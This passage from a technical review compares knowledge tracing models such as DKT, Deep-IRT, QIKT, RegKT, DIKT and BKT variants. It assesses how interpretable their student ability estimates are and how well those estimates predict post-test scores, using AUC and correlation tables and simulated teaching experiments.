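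Some of that variation is reasonable, since a student can be better at fractions than at decimals. But the ability network can also use k to respond to how hard the question is. In the example, 3θ − β was 1.2, and it would also be 1.2 if θ were 0.4 and β were 0. The network could make much the same shift for every student who meets this question, moving the question's difficulty out of β and into θ, and the predictions would hardly change. Training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't determine how the network divides difficulty between θ and β.

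The original DKVMN predicts P = σ(W₄f + b₄), where W₄f is a weighted sum of the same list f. If β were always zero, Deep-IRT would be almost the same model, and its "ability" would be little more than a rescaled log-odds of a right answer. That may be why the IRT formula reduces accuracy so little. The table gives the AUCs.

| Data | DKT | DKVMN | Deep-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.8156 | 0.8161 | 0.8165 |
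| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.7285 | 0.7294 | 0.7288 |
| Statics | 0.8271 | 0.8317 | 0.8309 |
| Simulated students | 0.8165 | 0.8297 | 0.8298 |
| Hong Kong mathematics app | 0.6942 | 0.6840 | 0.6869 |

None of the AUC differences between DKVMN and Deep-IRT was statistically significant.

Yeung checked the difficulty estimates against other sources, using 131 questions from the Hong Kong app. The share of students who got a question wrong on their first attempt had a correlation of 0.96 with IRT's estimates and 0.56 with Deep-IRT's. The publisher's ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard had correlations of 0.40 with that share, 0.39 with IRT's estimates and 0.08 with Deep-IRT's.

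Yeung describes Deep-IRT's difficulties as agreeing with most of the other sources, and wonders whether they might be more accurate. The figures give little reason to think so. Some disagreement is natural, because Deep-IRT learned from all attempts and IRT only from first attempts. But we would also expect the correlations to be low if part of each question's difficulty had ended up in θ.

Yeung tested the ability estimates much less thoroughly, plotting them for one ASSISTments student over 50 answers. The student's estimated ability on longer equations rose when the student got a question on them wrong, and fell while the student was answering shorter equations correctly. Yeung reports both problems and recognises the first as one that Yeung and Yeung had found in DKT's predictions. An IRT formula at the end of the network can't prevent that problem, because the memory update happens earlier.

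### Separating the student from the question

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Sequential Knowledge Tracing Models with Question-centric Cognitive Representations*, kept the student and the question further apart. Their model, QIKT, adds up three scores:

P = σ(α + β + ζ)

- α, the "knowledge acquisition" score, comes from a recurrent network that receives the exact questions, their skills and the student's answers.
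- β, the "knowledge mastery" score, comes from a second recurrent network that receives only the skills and answers. (It has nothing to do with β in Deep-IRT.)
- ζ, the "problem solving" score, combines the state of the second network with the next question.

Only ζ depends on the next question, so α + β stays the same whichever question comes next. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so the student's part of the total is 0.9. A hard question with ζ = −0.6 gives a total of 0.3 and a 0.57 chance of success, while an easy one with ζ = 0.3 gives a total of 1.2 and a 0.77 chance.

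That is closer to IRT than Deep-IRT's θ, but ζ depends on the student's state as well as the question's difficulty, so two students can have different values of ζ on the same question. ζ can therefore include some of what a teacher would call ability.

Chen and colleagues also added a penalty to make each score predict the answers on its own. This gives α and β some meaning. Neither contains information about the next question, so each alone can at best estimate how likely the student is to get a typical next question right.

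However, the three separate targets conflict with the combined one. If the true chance is 0.73, each score must be 1.0 to predict it alone, but the three then add up to 3.0, which gives a prediction of 0.95. If the scores instead share a total of 1.0 equally, the combined prediction is right but each score alone gives 0.58. The trained scores have to fall somewhere in between, so a teacher can't read α or β as an ability on IRT's scale.

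QIKT's accuracy was good. The next table compares it with DKT, with an earlier version of DKT that ends in an IRT formula, and with IEKT, an opaque model that also uses both questions and skills.

| Data | DKT | DKT with IRT formula | IEKT | QIKT without IRT formula | QIKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.7541 | 0.7591 | 0.7861 | 0.7887 | 0.7878 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.8149 | 0.8290 | 0.8416 | 0.8327 | 0.8408 |
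| NIPS Task 3/4 | 0.7689 | 0.7695 | 0.8045 | 0.8037 | 0.8044 |

QIKT's lead over DKT comes at least partly from having more information, since DKT received only skill labels here. IEKT is the fairer comparison, and the two are practically tied. Adding a final step that looks like IRT evidently reduces accuracy very little. The IRT formula lowered QIKT's AUC by 0.0009 on one data set and raised it on the other two. In the same tests, Deep-IRT scored at most 0.0014 below DKVMN.

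To check that the estimates made sense, Chen and colleagues picked one student at random and followed six skills over 50 questions. The estimate for one skill fell as the student kept getting questions on it wrong, and the estimate for another rose during a run of right answers. A running percentage of right answers would also have passed this check.

### A penalty towards an IRT ability

RegKT leaves DKT's equations as they are and adds one output, a single number for the student:

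v(t) = W₅h(t) + b₃

Before training the network, Girard and colleagues fit the simplest IRT model to the training students, which gives each of them an ability θ. The loss for one student is then

loss = DKT's usual penalty + ε · distance(v(T), θ)

where v(T) is the new output after the student's last answer. The distance can be the squared difference, for example. If v(T) is 0.8, θ is 1.3 and ε is 0.1, the extra penalty is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary DKT, and a larger ε makes agreement with IRT more important relative to predicting answers.

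| Data | IRT | DKT | RegKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| RoboMission | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Students simulated with BKT | 0.681 | 0.708 | 0.727 |
| Students simulated with multidimensional IRT | 0.612 | 0.712 | 0.732 |

RegKT had a higher AUC than DKT on all five data sets, most clearly on ASSISTments. IRT's low scores should be read with some caution because Girard and colleagues tested on new students. Basic IRT has no fitted ability for new students, so it may have had little besides the questions' difficulty to predict from. Wilson and colleagues' IRT models, which updated their ability estimates as students worked, had performed about as well as DKT.

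Girard and colleagues deliberately kept their experiments small. The fractions data has 535 students and 20 exercises. For ASSISTments, they kept only the 500 most common questions, with about 2,675 students, and used a hidden state of five numbers instead of the original DKT's 200. They argue that the penalty stops a network from fitting noise when data is scarce. Their simulations are consistent with this, since RegKT beat DKT when the simulated students followed a simpler model. On RoboMission, with over 20,000 students, the gain was only 0.003. They leave open how RegKT would perform on the millions of students that a large platform has.

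The target for v is one fixed ability for each student's whole record, which does not suit a model of learning, where ability should change. Basic IRT ignores the order of answers, so the penalty pushes v towards the same final value whether a student's right answers came first or last. As ε gives the penalty more weight, v becomes more like an average over the record and less like an estimate of what the student can do now.

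RegKT also doesn't use v to make its predictions. It is a side output, so deleting it from the trained network would leave every predicted answer the same. Deep-IRT, by contrast, computes the chance of a right answer from θ, so changing θ changes the prediction. RegKT's equations even allow v to rise while the predictions for most questions fall. Because v is part of the model, Girard and colleagues suggest that explanations based on it are more faithful than post-hoc ones, but like a probe's estimate, v plays no part in predicting the answers.

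The main check on RegKT is a graph of v for one student who was not in the training data. Over time, v approaches a dotted line labeled "ground truth" proficiency. According to a footnote, no true value exists, and the line is an IRT estimate from the full data set. The student's own answers therefore helped determine the line, and the network also received those answers as input. So the match shows only that RegKT can approximate an IRT estimate for a new student.

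Girard and colleagues could have compared v with the true abilities of their simulated students, but they used the simulations only to compare AUCs.

### An explicit learning process

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIKT*, went further and built a small theory of learning and forgetting into the network. DIKT gives each skill a state m between 0 and 1. After each exercise, a neural network estimates how much "effective learning time" the student has gained on the skill and how much "idle time" has passed. Two formulas then update the state:

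m₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−γα(T − β)))

m = m₁ · exp(−λ · idle time)

T is the total learning time so far, α sets how fast the skill grows, β is the value of T at which the state passes one half, λ is the forgetting rate and γ is a constant. Suppose γα is 4 and β is 0.5. When T reaches 1.0, m₁ is 0.88. With a forgetting rate of 0.2 and an idle time of 0.5, the state falls to 0.80. The model then computes the T that would have given 0.80 and continues from that value.

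To predict an answer, DIKT computes the student's chance of success on each skill the question needs and multiplies these chances. If a question needs fractions and decimals, and the student has a 0.9 chance on fractions and a 0.5 chance on decimals, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A teacher can see that decimals are the main obstacle. Raising the decimals chance to 0.8 would lift the prediction to 0.72, while raising the fractions chance to 1 would lift it only to 0.50. DKT would output 0.45 without the chance for each skill.

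DIKT's state m doesn't depend on the next question, unlike Deep-IRT's θ, and it feeds into the prediction, unlike RegKT's v. Training also penalises the model if its predicted chance of a correct answer on a skill doesn't rise with m. This makes m a more plausible ability estimate than θ or v.

The breakdown by skill is less certain than it looks, however, because the log records only whether the whole answer was right, and 0.5 × 0.9 is also 0.45. If every question that needs decimals also needs fractions, a pattern of wrong answers can't show which skill is missing. The network will still assign a chance to each skill, and a teacher might spend a week on the wrong topic. The data can distinguish the skills only if some questions test them separately or in different combinations.

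The labels on the time variables are also doubtful. DIKT's inputs are the exercise, its skills and the answer, without any dates or times. Two students with identical answers get the same "idle time" even if one continued at once and the other came back after the summer holidays. The state can fall only through this term, so the model treats a wrong answer as forgetting even when it shows that the earlier estimate was too high. BKT, by contrast, can lower its estimate because a wrong answer is evidence that the student never knew the skill.

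Other training penalties build in assumptions that are false for some students. One pushes every state towards zero at the start, although many students already know some of the skills. Another pushes the chance of success towards zero when the state is zero, but a student who knows nothing will still get a four-option multiple-choice question right about a quarter of the time by guessing.

Wu and colleagues cite the smooth, bounded curves that DIKT produces for each skill as a sign of interpretability. The curves would look orderly even if they described the students badly, because the formulas keep them between 0 and 1 and a further penalty makes them smooth.

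On accuracy, DIKT beat all seven rivals on three data sets. Its average lead over the best rival was 2.04 AUC points, or 0.0204.

| Data | DKT | Best rival | DIKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.7561 | 0.8016 (DSN-KT) | 0.8272 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.7178 | 0.7645 (QIKT) | 0.7925 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.8149 | 0.8408 (QIKT) | 0.8485 |

The size of this lead is doubtful because the models may not have been tested on the same data. On the algebra data, the scores for DKT, QIKT and three other competing models were probably copied from Chen and colleagues. They match the published scores to four decimal places, even though Chen and colleagues' version of the data had 607,013 answers and this one had 809,694.

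The other reason, potentially more serious, is that DIKT's equations take the growth and forgetting rates from the network's hidden state at the end of the student's record. If the tests followed those equations, the prediction for the tenth answer in a record of 200 used rates that already reflected the tenth answer and the 190 after it. A tutor working with a student in real time has no later answers to use. When Wu and colleagues removed the whole skill-state module, the AUC fell by between 0.06 and 0.11. They take this as evidence that explicit states help prediction, but losing access to later answers through the rates could cause a similar drop.

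DIKT also lets a user change a state and see how the prediction changes. For one student and question, raising the state of skill 31 by 0.1 would raise the predicted chance of success by about 0.03, while changing skill 57 would make almost no difference. A second tool adds learning time early in the record and recalculates the later states. The extra time had a lasting effect on a skill with a low state and hardly any on one already near its maximum, which follows fairly directly from the S-shaped growth formula.

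Wu and colleagues say that the tools probe the model's behaviour and don't identify causes, so these results are not advice about what to teach. They also describe multiplying the chances as a way of combining them, not a strict causal equation. They leave expert assessment and trials in real teaching to future work.

Some recent designs explain predictions without any ability estimate. *Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents PLKT, which compares short runs of past answers with two versions of the next question, one answered correctly and one incorrectly. PLKT represents each of these as a set of Beta distributions, which can express uncertainty as well as a level. For example, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have an average of 0.8, but the second expresses much less uncertainty.

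For a student about to answer a counting question, PLKT gave high weights to earlier right answers on addition and subtraction and low weights to mistakes in geometry, which seems sensible. But as with attention, a weight is only one of the numbers that determine a past answer's effect, and the dimensions of the Beta distributions have no labels. PLKT had the highest AUC on all five data sets it was tested on, including 0.812 on ASSISTments 2009 against 0.775 for the next-best model. It gives a teacher a list of relevant past answers but no statement of what the student knows.

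### Making the readable model more flexible

Another approach starts with a model whose variables already have a meaning and improves it with neural-network tools. In *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, Khajah rewrote BKT as a recurrent network. Its hidden state for a skill has two entries, one for "known" and one for "unknown", and the update between answers is BKT's calculation with forgetting added. Standard neural-network software can then fit the parameters, so a researcher can extend the model without devising a new fitting method each time.

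Khajah also made it faster. BKT normally processes one answer at a time, but five answers allow only 2⁵ = 32 sequences of "known" and "unknown", and a graphics card can evaluate them all at once. Processing several answers together cut running times by 15 to 47%. A specialised C++ program was still faster, but harder to modify.

The rewritten BKT includes an overall ability for each student, which the group's 2016 version already had, and adds a separate adjustment for each problem:

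log-odds of guessing = skill's guess level + problem's adjustment + θ

log-odds of slipping = skill's slip level + problem's adjustment − θ

With the guess and slip probabilities used earlier, 0.2 and 0.1, a student with θ = 1 would guess correctly 40% of the time and slip 4%. A student with θ = −1 would guess correctly 8% of the time and slip 23%.

For a new student, the model runs BKT at 13 levels of ability between −3 and 3 and gives more weight to the levels that predict the student's answers well. For example, with only three levels, −1, 0 and 1, each starts with a weight of one third. If there is a 0.3 chance that the student already knows the skill, one right answer changes the weights to 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. This ability is part of the calculation that predicts the answers, so unlike RegKT's v, it needs no target from another model.

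One version describes each student by four abilities (learning, retaining, guessing and avoiding slips), so it can represent a student who learns slowly but forgets little. It sorts students into 20 typical profiles to keep the calculation manageable.

On seven of eight data sets from Gervet and colleagues' study, Khajah's extended models came within 0.04 AUC of the best model. They matched DKT on ASSISTments 2009 and nearly matched it on the algebra data, but trailed the best model on both. A gap of up to 0.04 is larger than the loss from using the IRT formula in Deep-IRT or QIKT, so a company might reasonably prefer one of those two models for some uses.

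Pavlik and Eglington report in *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* that an automatic search for useful features can find simple logistic regression models that outperform both DKT and the attention model SAKT. *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation* keeps BKT and uses a neural network to generate its parameters, on the grounds that models such as DKT lose the direct estimate of mastery.

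Khajah criticises Deep-IRT because nobody can say what each number in a question's list means. Khajah's own labels also need care, and Khajah warns readers not to confuse θ with knowledge of a skill. In the example above, a student with θ = 1 who has certainly not learned a skill still has a 40% chance of answering correctly. Khajah adds that θ would be unnecessary if the skill tags were good enough to make the skills fully independent. On that view, θ partly measures faults in the tagging, so it would be the wrong number for a school to use to rank students.

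The meaning of "skill" is also uncertain when the model discovers the skills itself. On records of 22 students solving equations, the model used the text of each step to form 15 skills. Its AUC of about 0.69 was similar to that of BKT with 114 tags from experts. Khajah struggled to name the discovered skills until the paper's reviewers suggested descriptions, such as moving all the variable terms to one side.

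In the run that Khajah describes, two of the four most common discovered skills had a learning probability of only 0.004. A student who lacked one of them would have about a one-in-three chance of acquiring it in 100 exercises. These skills may be closer to groups of similarly difficult steps than to things students learn by practising. Khajah suggests setting a minimum learning probability. This would make the discovered skills look more like skills, but it would also build in learning that may not be in the data.

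Khajah tested the new version on simulated students with known BKT parameters, a check that the network designers mostly left out. It recovered those parameters slightly better than a standard fitting method did. Its estimates were more accurate for the guess, slip and starting probabilities than for the chances of learning and forgetting, which affect the answers only indirectly. A teacher should therefore trust a learning rate from BKT less than a slip rate, even when the model's assumptions are true.

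The same experiment showed that BKT's labels can be reversed, because nothing in the fitting procedure forces the "known" state to be the one in which students do better. If the procedure returned a guess probability of 0.9 and a slip probability of 0.8, students in the "unknown" state would be right 90% of the time and those in the "known" state 20% of the time. Anyone who reads the two probabilities can notice this and swap the labels. In Deep-IRT, by contrast, finding out how much of a question's difficulty has ended up in the student's "ability" would mean working out the combined effect of tens of thousands of weights.

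## Whether ability estimates predict later test scores

The designers of these models mostly checked their ability estimates against answers from the same software, if they checked them at all. Teachers usually want to know what a student can do without the software, and a post-test measures that more directly. In two studies that used a post-test, BKT's own ability estimates generally predicted scores less well than a simple average of predicted answers, which DKT can also supply. But in the one study that tried both, counting a student's right answers worked about as well as averaging DKT's predictions.

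### Reasons for using a post-test

A student using tutoring software gets feedback after every answer and often meets several similar questions in a row. A model can predict the next answer well by picking up on these temporary conditions, or on the kind of distraction that Khajah and colleagues described. In *Predicting Students' Future Success* (2024), Pu, Yan and Zhang argued for predicting post-test scores instead, because they depend less on temporary conditions.

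Corbett and Anderson compared BKT's estimates with test scores while developing the model in the 1990s. According to *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Scruggs, Baker and McLaren, 2019), BKT tended to overestimate how well students would do, especially those who had needed more remedial practice. Scruggs and colleagues knew of no paper making a similar comparison for DKT or its successors. One obstacle, according to *Module 4*, a set of teaching slides on deep knowledge tracing, is that most large data sets don't include post-test scores.

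### All Opportunities Averaged

Scruggs and colleagues found a simple way to get an ability estimate for each skill from DKT, now called All Opportunities Averaged, or AOA. DKT predicts the chance of a right answer for every question a student attempts, and AOA is the mean of those predictions over all the student's questions on a skill. If a student attempts three fraction questions and the predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the estimate for fractions is 0.6.

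This requires only a record of the network's predictions and a skill tag for each question, with no change to the network. The same calculation works for BKT, PFA or any other model that predicts answers.

The researchers compared ability estimates with test scores for 598 sixth-grade students, who spent six days learning about decimals in an online tutor and then took a 43-question test. They used the version of DKT with Yeung and Yeung's penalties against erratic predictions. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each estimate and the students' test scores. DKVMN is the memory network on which Deep-IRT was built.

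| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing a sequence | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PFA, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PFA, built-in | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| BKT, built-in | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Averaged DKT predicted later test scores clearly better than BKT's built-in estimate on the first two skills, but the differences on the other two were not statistically significant. Averaged PFA did about as well as averaged DKT on all four skills, so most of the improvement seems to come from the averaging rather than the neural network.

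The built-in estimates are the models' values after all the practice. Each student had 9 to 12 problems per skill, and nearly all the final estimates for three of the four skills were close to 0 or 1, although few students got all or none of the test questions right. Averaging includes predictions from earlier in the practice, when the predictions still differed between students. This can't fully explain why averaging helped, because it also helped for ordering decimals, where no final estimate was above 0.95 or below 0.05.

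The choice of correlation also matters. A Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so bunching estimates together near 1 can lower it. Suppose four students score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on the test, and a model's estimates for them are 0.05, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. The estimates are in the right order, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.81. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is 1.

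PFA is especially vulnerable to this because Scruggs and colleagues used its final probability. Khalid and colleagues use the log-odds as PFA's ability estimate, and the same students would not bunch together on that scale.

### The Decimal Point study

*How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out* (Baker, Scruggs and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with more models and Spearman correlations. The data came from 500 US middle-school students who played the game *Decimal Point* during maths lessons for seven days. The students made 68,033 attempts at questions in the game and then took a 37-question test.

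Six of the ten algorithms in the study had built-in ability estimates: BKT, PFA, IRT, hierarchical IRT and two versions of Elo. "Single-skill" Elo treats each skill separately, while "multivariate" Elo adds an overall ability for each student. DKT, DKVMN and logistic knowledge tracing had no built-in estimate that the researchers could use for the test's skills. The tenth algorithm was the share of questions a student got right on the first attempt.

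The logistic model had a term for each student and each question, one for the amount of practice on a skill, and one for past success, weighted toward recent answers. The last column of the table is the mean of the other five.

| Estimate | Addition | Bucket (larger or smaller) | Number line | Sequence | Sorting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
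| Multivariate Elo, averaged | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| PFA, built-in | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Multivariate Elo, built-in | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Single-skill Elo, averaged | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
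| Share right on first attempt | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| PFA, averaged | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| IRT, built-in | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Hierarchical IRT, built-in | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| DKT, averaged | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Hierarchical IRT, averaged | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
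| IRT, averaged | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Single-skill Elo, built-in | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| BKT, built-in | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Baker and colleagues write in their abstract that built-in estimates did worse than averaged ones, but the correlations support this less firmly than the abstract suggests. Averaging raised the mean correlation for BKT and both versions of Elo, but lowered it for PFA and both versions of IRT. PFA's built-in estimate ranked last in 2019 but fourth here, perhaps partly because Spearman correlations ignore how closely the estimates are bunched together.

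The abstract better fits the results on the other measure, root mean square error, which is roughly the typical gap between an estimate and a test score when both run from 0 to 1. By that measure, averaging helped all six models overall. PFA's built-in estimates had a typical error of about 0.45, because nearly all of them were above 0.99 or below 0.01. They ranked students fairly well but would badly mislead a teacher who read them as expected scores.

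For IRT and Elo, however, the researchers had to convert the ability estimates to the 0-to-1 scale, and their method gives a student of average ability 0.5 whether the test is easy or hard. Some of the error therefore comes from the conversion.

Baker and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant. The errors were skewed, with many outliers, which violated the assumptions of the standard tests. Testing each skill separately would have required so many tests that no result would have remained significant after correcting for their number. With 500 students, a correlation of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Comparisons on the same students are more precise, but the order in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. The test also had only two number-line questions and three for the bucket skill.

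### The simple baseline

Khalid and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that a very simple baseline tends to beat the ability estimates of most models, even state-of-the-art ones. If they meant the share of first attempts that were correct, the claim about most models is fair. That baseline had a higher mean correlation than four of the six built-in estimates, all except PFA and multivariate Elo. But the averaged logistic model, multivariate Elo and DKVMN all beat it on every skill. The claim about state-of-the-art models is doubtful, because the two deep models had no built-in estimates in this comparison.

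The baseline beat averaged DKT on four of the five skills, though mostly by 0.01 or 0.02. A teacher with a list of right and wrong answers could therefore have ranked the students about as well as DKT did. Baker and colleagues suggest that DKT did poorly because it had few answers per skill. The 2019 study did not include this baseline, so counting right answers might have matched DKT's much better results there too.

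### A study that favoured BKT

*Deep Learning vs. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Mao, Lin and Chi, 2018) seemed to find the opposite. It used records from 169 students of a physics tutor and 475 students of a probability tutor. BKT predicted overall post-test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with typical errors of 0.147 for physics and 0.162 for probability. A long short-term memory network had errors of 0.183 and 0.179.

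The network that BKT outperformed was not DKT in the usual sense, although Khalid and colleagues call it DKT. DKT learns from every answer, so even a small data set gives it tens of thousands of examples. Mao and colleagues instead trained their network to predict each student's test score directly, so it had only one example per student. In the physics data, with a fifth of the students held out each time, it learned from only about 135 scores.

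They also fitted a linear regression to predict test scores from BKT's final probability for each skill (7 skills in physics and 10 in probability). The regression could correct estimates that were too high and give more weight to the skills that mattered most on the test. Scruggs and colleagues instead compared BKT's estimate for each skill directly with the score on that skill. Both results can therefore be right, because BKT's estimates may contain useful information about a test even if they aren't good predictions without adjustment.

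Mao and colleagues offer another explanation. Their tutors sometimes told students the next step instead of asking for it, and the log didn't record how long students spent reading. They suspect that this noise hurt the network.

The network was better than BKT at predicting which students had gained from the teaching, with AUCs of 0.740 and 0.715 against 0.665 and 0.662. Students counted as gaining if they moved to a higher third of the class between the pre-test and the post-test, or stayed in the top third. This measure is crude because a student who rose from the bottom to the top of the lowest third counted as not gaining.

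### Larger and more recent checks

Pu and colleagues had far more data, from 34,652 students who used ASSISTments for homework and took tests there at the end of each unit. None of the test questions had appeared in the homework. The models predicted each test answer from the homework alone, and the researchers scored them on two halves of the test data.

| Model | AUC, first half | AUC, second half |
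|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| Simplest IRT model | 0.763 | 0.765 |
| AKT (an attention model) | 0.777 | 0.762 |
| Wide & Deep IRT | 0.791 | 0.786 |

IRT's large lead over DKT may be due to its access to individual questions rather than its explicit ability estimate. DKT received only skill labels, so it couldn't distinguish a hard test question from an easy one on the same skill. AKT is as opaque as DKT but received the individual questions, and it did about as well as IRT.

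The best model, Wide & Deep IRT, has an explicit ability estimate. A small neural network scores each homework answer, and the mean score is used as the student's ability, θ, in the IRT formula. The model resembles AOA, except that Pu and colleagues trained the scoring network on test answers. They also gave the model behavioural information, such as whether a student asked for the answer before trying. The same information didn't help DKT or AKT, possibly because those networks learn mainly what helps predict the next answer.

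*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) provides less direct evidence. In its experiment, students whose tutor used BKT to adapt its support scored 72.3 on the post-test, while a control group with similar pre-test scores scored 65.7. This shows that a tutor can teach well with BKT, but a group whose tutor used deep reinforcement learning instead also outscored the control group.

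In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) looked at how students did on up to five questions after the point where a model would have moved them on. On ASSISTments data, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 improved later performance by 0.131 under DKT but by only 0.004 under BKT. At 0.80, DKT would have moved students on in 11% of cases and BKT in 89%, so DKT may have picked out the strongest students. BKT's AUC was only 0.567, well below its usual level, which suggests a poor fit. The later questions were all in the same software, so they are not a post-test.

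Some designers of new models still rely on simulated students. Cook, Zerouali and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to check that the ability estimates from *UNVaMP*, their hybrid of a neural network and multidimensional IRT, behave sensibly.

### Explicit estimates and averages

These results weaken the claim that a model needs a built-in ability estimate to show a teacher what students know. If a school recalculated AOA after every answer, DKT would have a number for each student and skill at each moment, which is all Khalid and colleagues' definition of interpretability requires. AOA predicted test scores better than BKT's explicit estimate on two of the four skills in the 2019 study.

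A good correlation with test scores is a limited achievement, because an estimate can get one largely by identifying which students were strong at the start. In Mao and colleagues' data, pre-test scores correlated with post-test scores at 0.76 and 0.67. AOA benefits from this because it includes the earliest predictions.

The same feature makes the average a bad way to decide when a student should stop practicing. Suppose the predictions for a student's first ten questions on a skill rise from 0.3 to 0.9 and average 0.69. If they then stay at 0.9, the student needs another 32 questions to bring the average up to 0.85. A student whose predictions fell from 0.9 to 0.3 could also average 0.69. BKT's final estimate is noisier, but it is meant to measure the student's current ability.

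Averages also depend on which questions a student gets. The students in both decimals studies worked on largely the same problems, so their averages were comparable. If a tutor always chose questions with a predicted success of about 0.7, every student's average would be close to 0.7, and AOA would be almost useless for telling which students were more able. The share of right answers has the same weakness. IRT and Elo avoid it by estimating the difficulty of each question separately.

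An explicit ability term may also be more useful inside a model than as a score shown to teachers. Two of the three best models in the *Decimal Point* study, logistic knowledge tracing and multivariate Elo, have a term for each student's overall level. Multivariate Elo's averaged predictions, which use that term and question difficulty, did better on every skill than its built-in estimate. DKVMN did nearly as well without such a term, so the term isn't essential.

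### Why tutors keep older models

According to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), tutoring systems still use BKT. Baker and colleagues argue that newer models have been adopted slowly partly because they don't give teachers useful information. AOA partly addresses this problem, at least where students work through similar questions.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reports that BKT was the most stable model on newer student data, while attention models lost accuracy significantly faster. A company that can't retrain its model often may therefore prefer BKT, even if a network is more accurate at first. Cook and colleagues, who work at the education company Amplify, warn that unstable estimates are unreliable in a working product.

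New questions are also a problem for a DKT network that labels each question separately, because it has no inputs or outputs for them until someone retrains it. *Module 4* notes that BKT and PFA have parameters for skills, which makes it much easier to add questions without retraining. If a publisher writes forty new fraction questions over the summer, BKT can use its existing fraction parameters for them in September.

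## Experiments with teachers and other decision-makers

An ability estimate helps students only if it leads to better teaching decisions. Khalid and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing BKT, PFA and DKT. They knew of no earlier user study that had compared how interpretable such models are. They first let each model make the teaching decisions, then had 12 teachers make them. BKT and PFA, which have ability estimates, did much better than DKT when the models made the decisions, but not when the teachers did.

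### Decisions made by the models

Both experiments used simulated students with two skills to learn and four tasks to practise on. Task 1 trained the first skill, task 2 trained the second, and tasks 3 and 4 trained both. Task 3 had a difficulty of 0 and the others had a difficulty of 1. Students started with an ability of 0 on each skill and reached mastery once both abilities were above 1.5.

After each task, the student's ability on every skill it trained went up:

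after a success, by 1 − P

after a failure, by 0.5 × (1 − P)

P is the student's chance of success on that skill. These students never forget, and they learn more from hard tasks than from easy ones. If the success curve has a slope of 1, a new student can expect a total gain of 0.78 from task 4, 0.63 from task 3, and 0.46 from task 1 or 2.

The models didn't know these gains and had to estimate them from their own equations. PFA's estimate is simple, because each success adds γ to the student's ability on a skill and each failure adds ρ. For BKT, the gain is the expected rise in the probability that the student knows the skill. (The published formula leaves out the chance of learning, which would make the expected gain on a single-skill task exactly zero. BKT chose tasks so well that the code presumably includes it.)

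DKT doesn't estimate ability, so Khalid and colleagues had to replace the rise in ability with the expected rise in predicted success over all four tasks, computed from imaginary answers as described earlier. This is reasonable, but it only works if the predictions move in sensible directions, and Yeung and Yeung had found that they often don't.

The researchers trained the models on 500 simulated students who did tasks in random order, then tested each model on 1,000 new ones.

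| Result | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting answers | 70.4% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Median tasks to mastery | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Tasks before the model stopped | mostly 6–8 | 9 | 30 (the limit) in most runs |
| Runs stopped before mastery | 0% | 0% | 24% |

DKT predicted answers slightly better than BKT but took more than twice as many tasks to bring students to mastery. It stopped too early in about a quarter of the runs, and in most runs it continued to the 30-task limit.

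The experiment favored the small models, however. DKT usually needs far more data than 500 students provide, and it was trained on random sequences of tasks, whereas a tutor may assign the same task several times in a row. PFA closely resembles the simulation because it uses the same S-shaped curve and has separate gains for successes and failures. The researchers also gave it a difficulty parameter. PFA's much higher accuracy suggests that it had an advantage, although the researchers argue that no model did because the simulation computes learning gains differently from all three.

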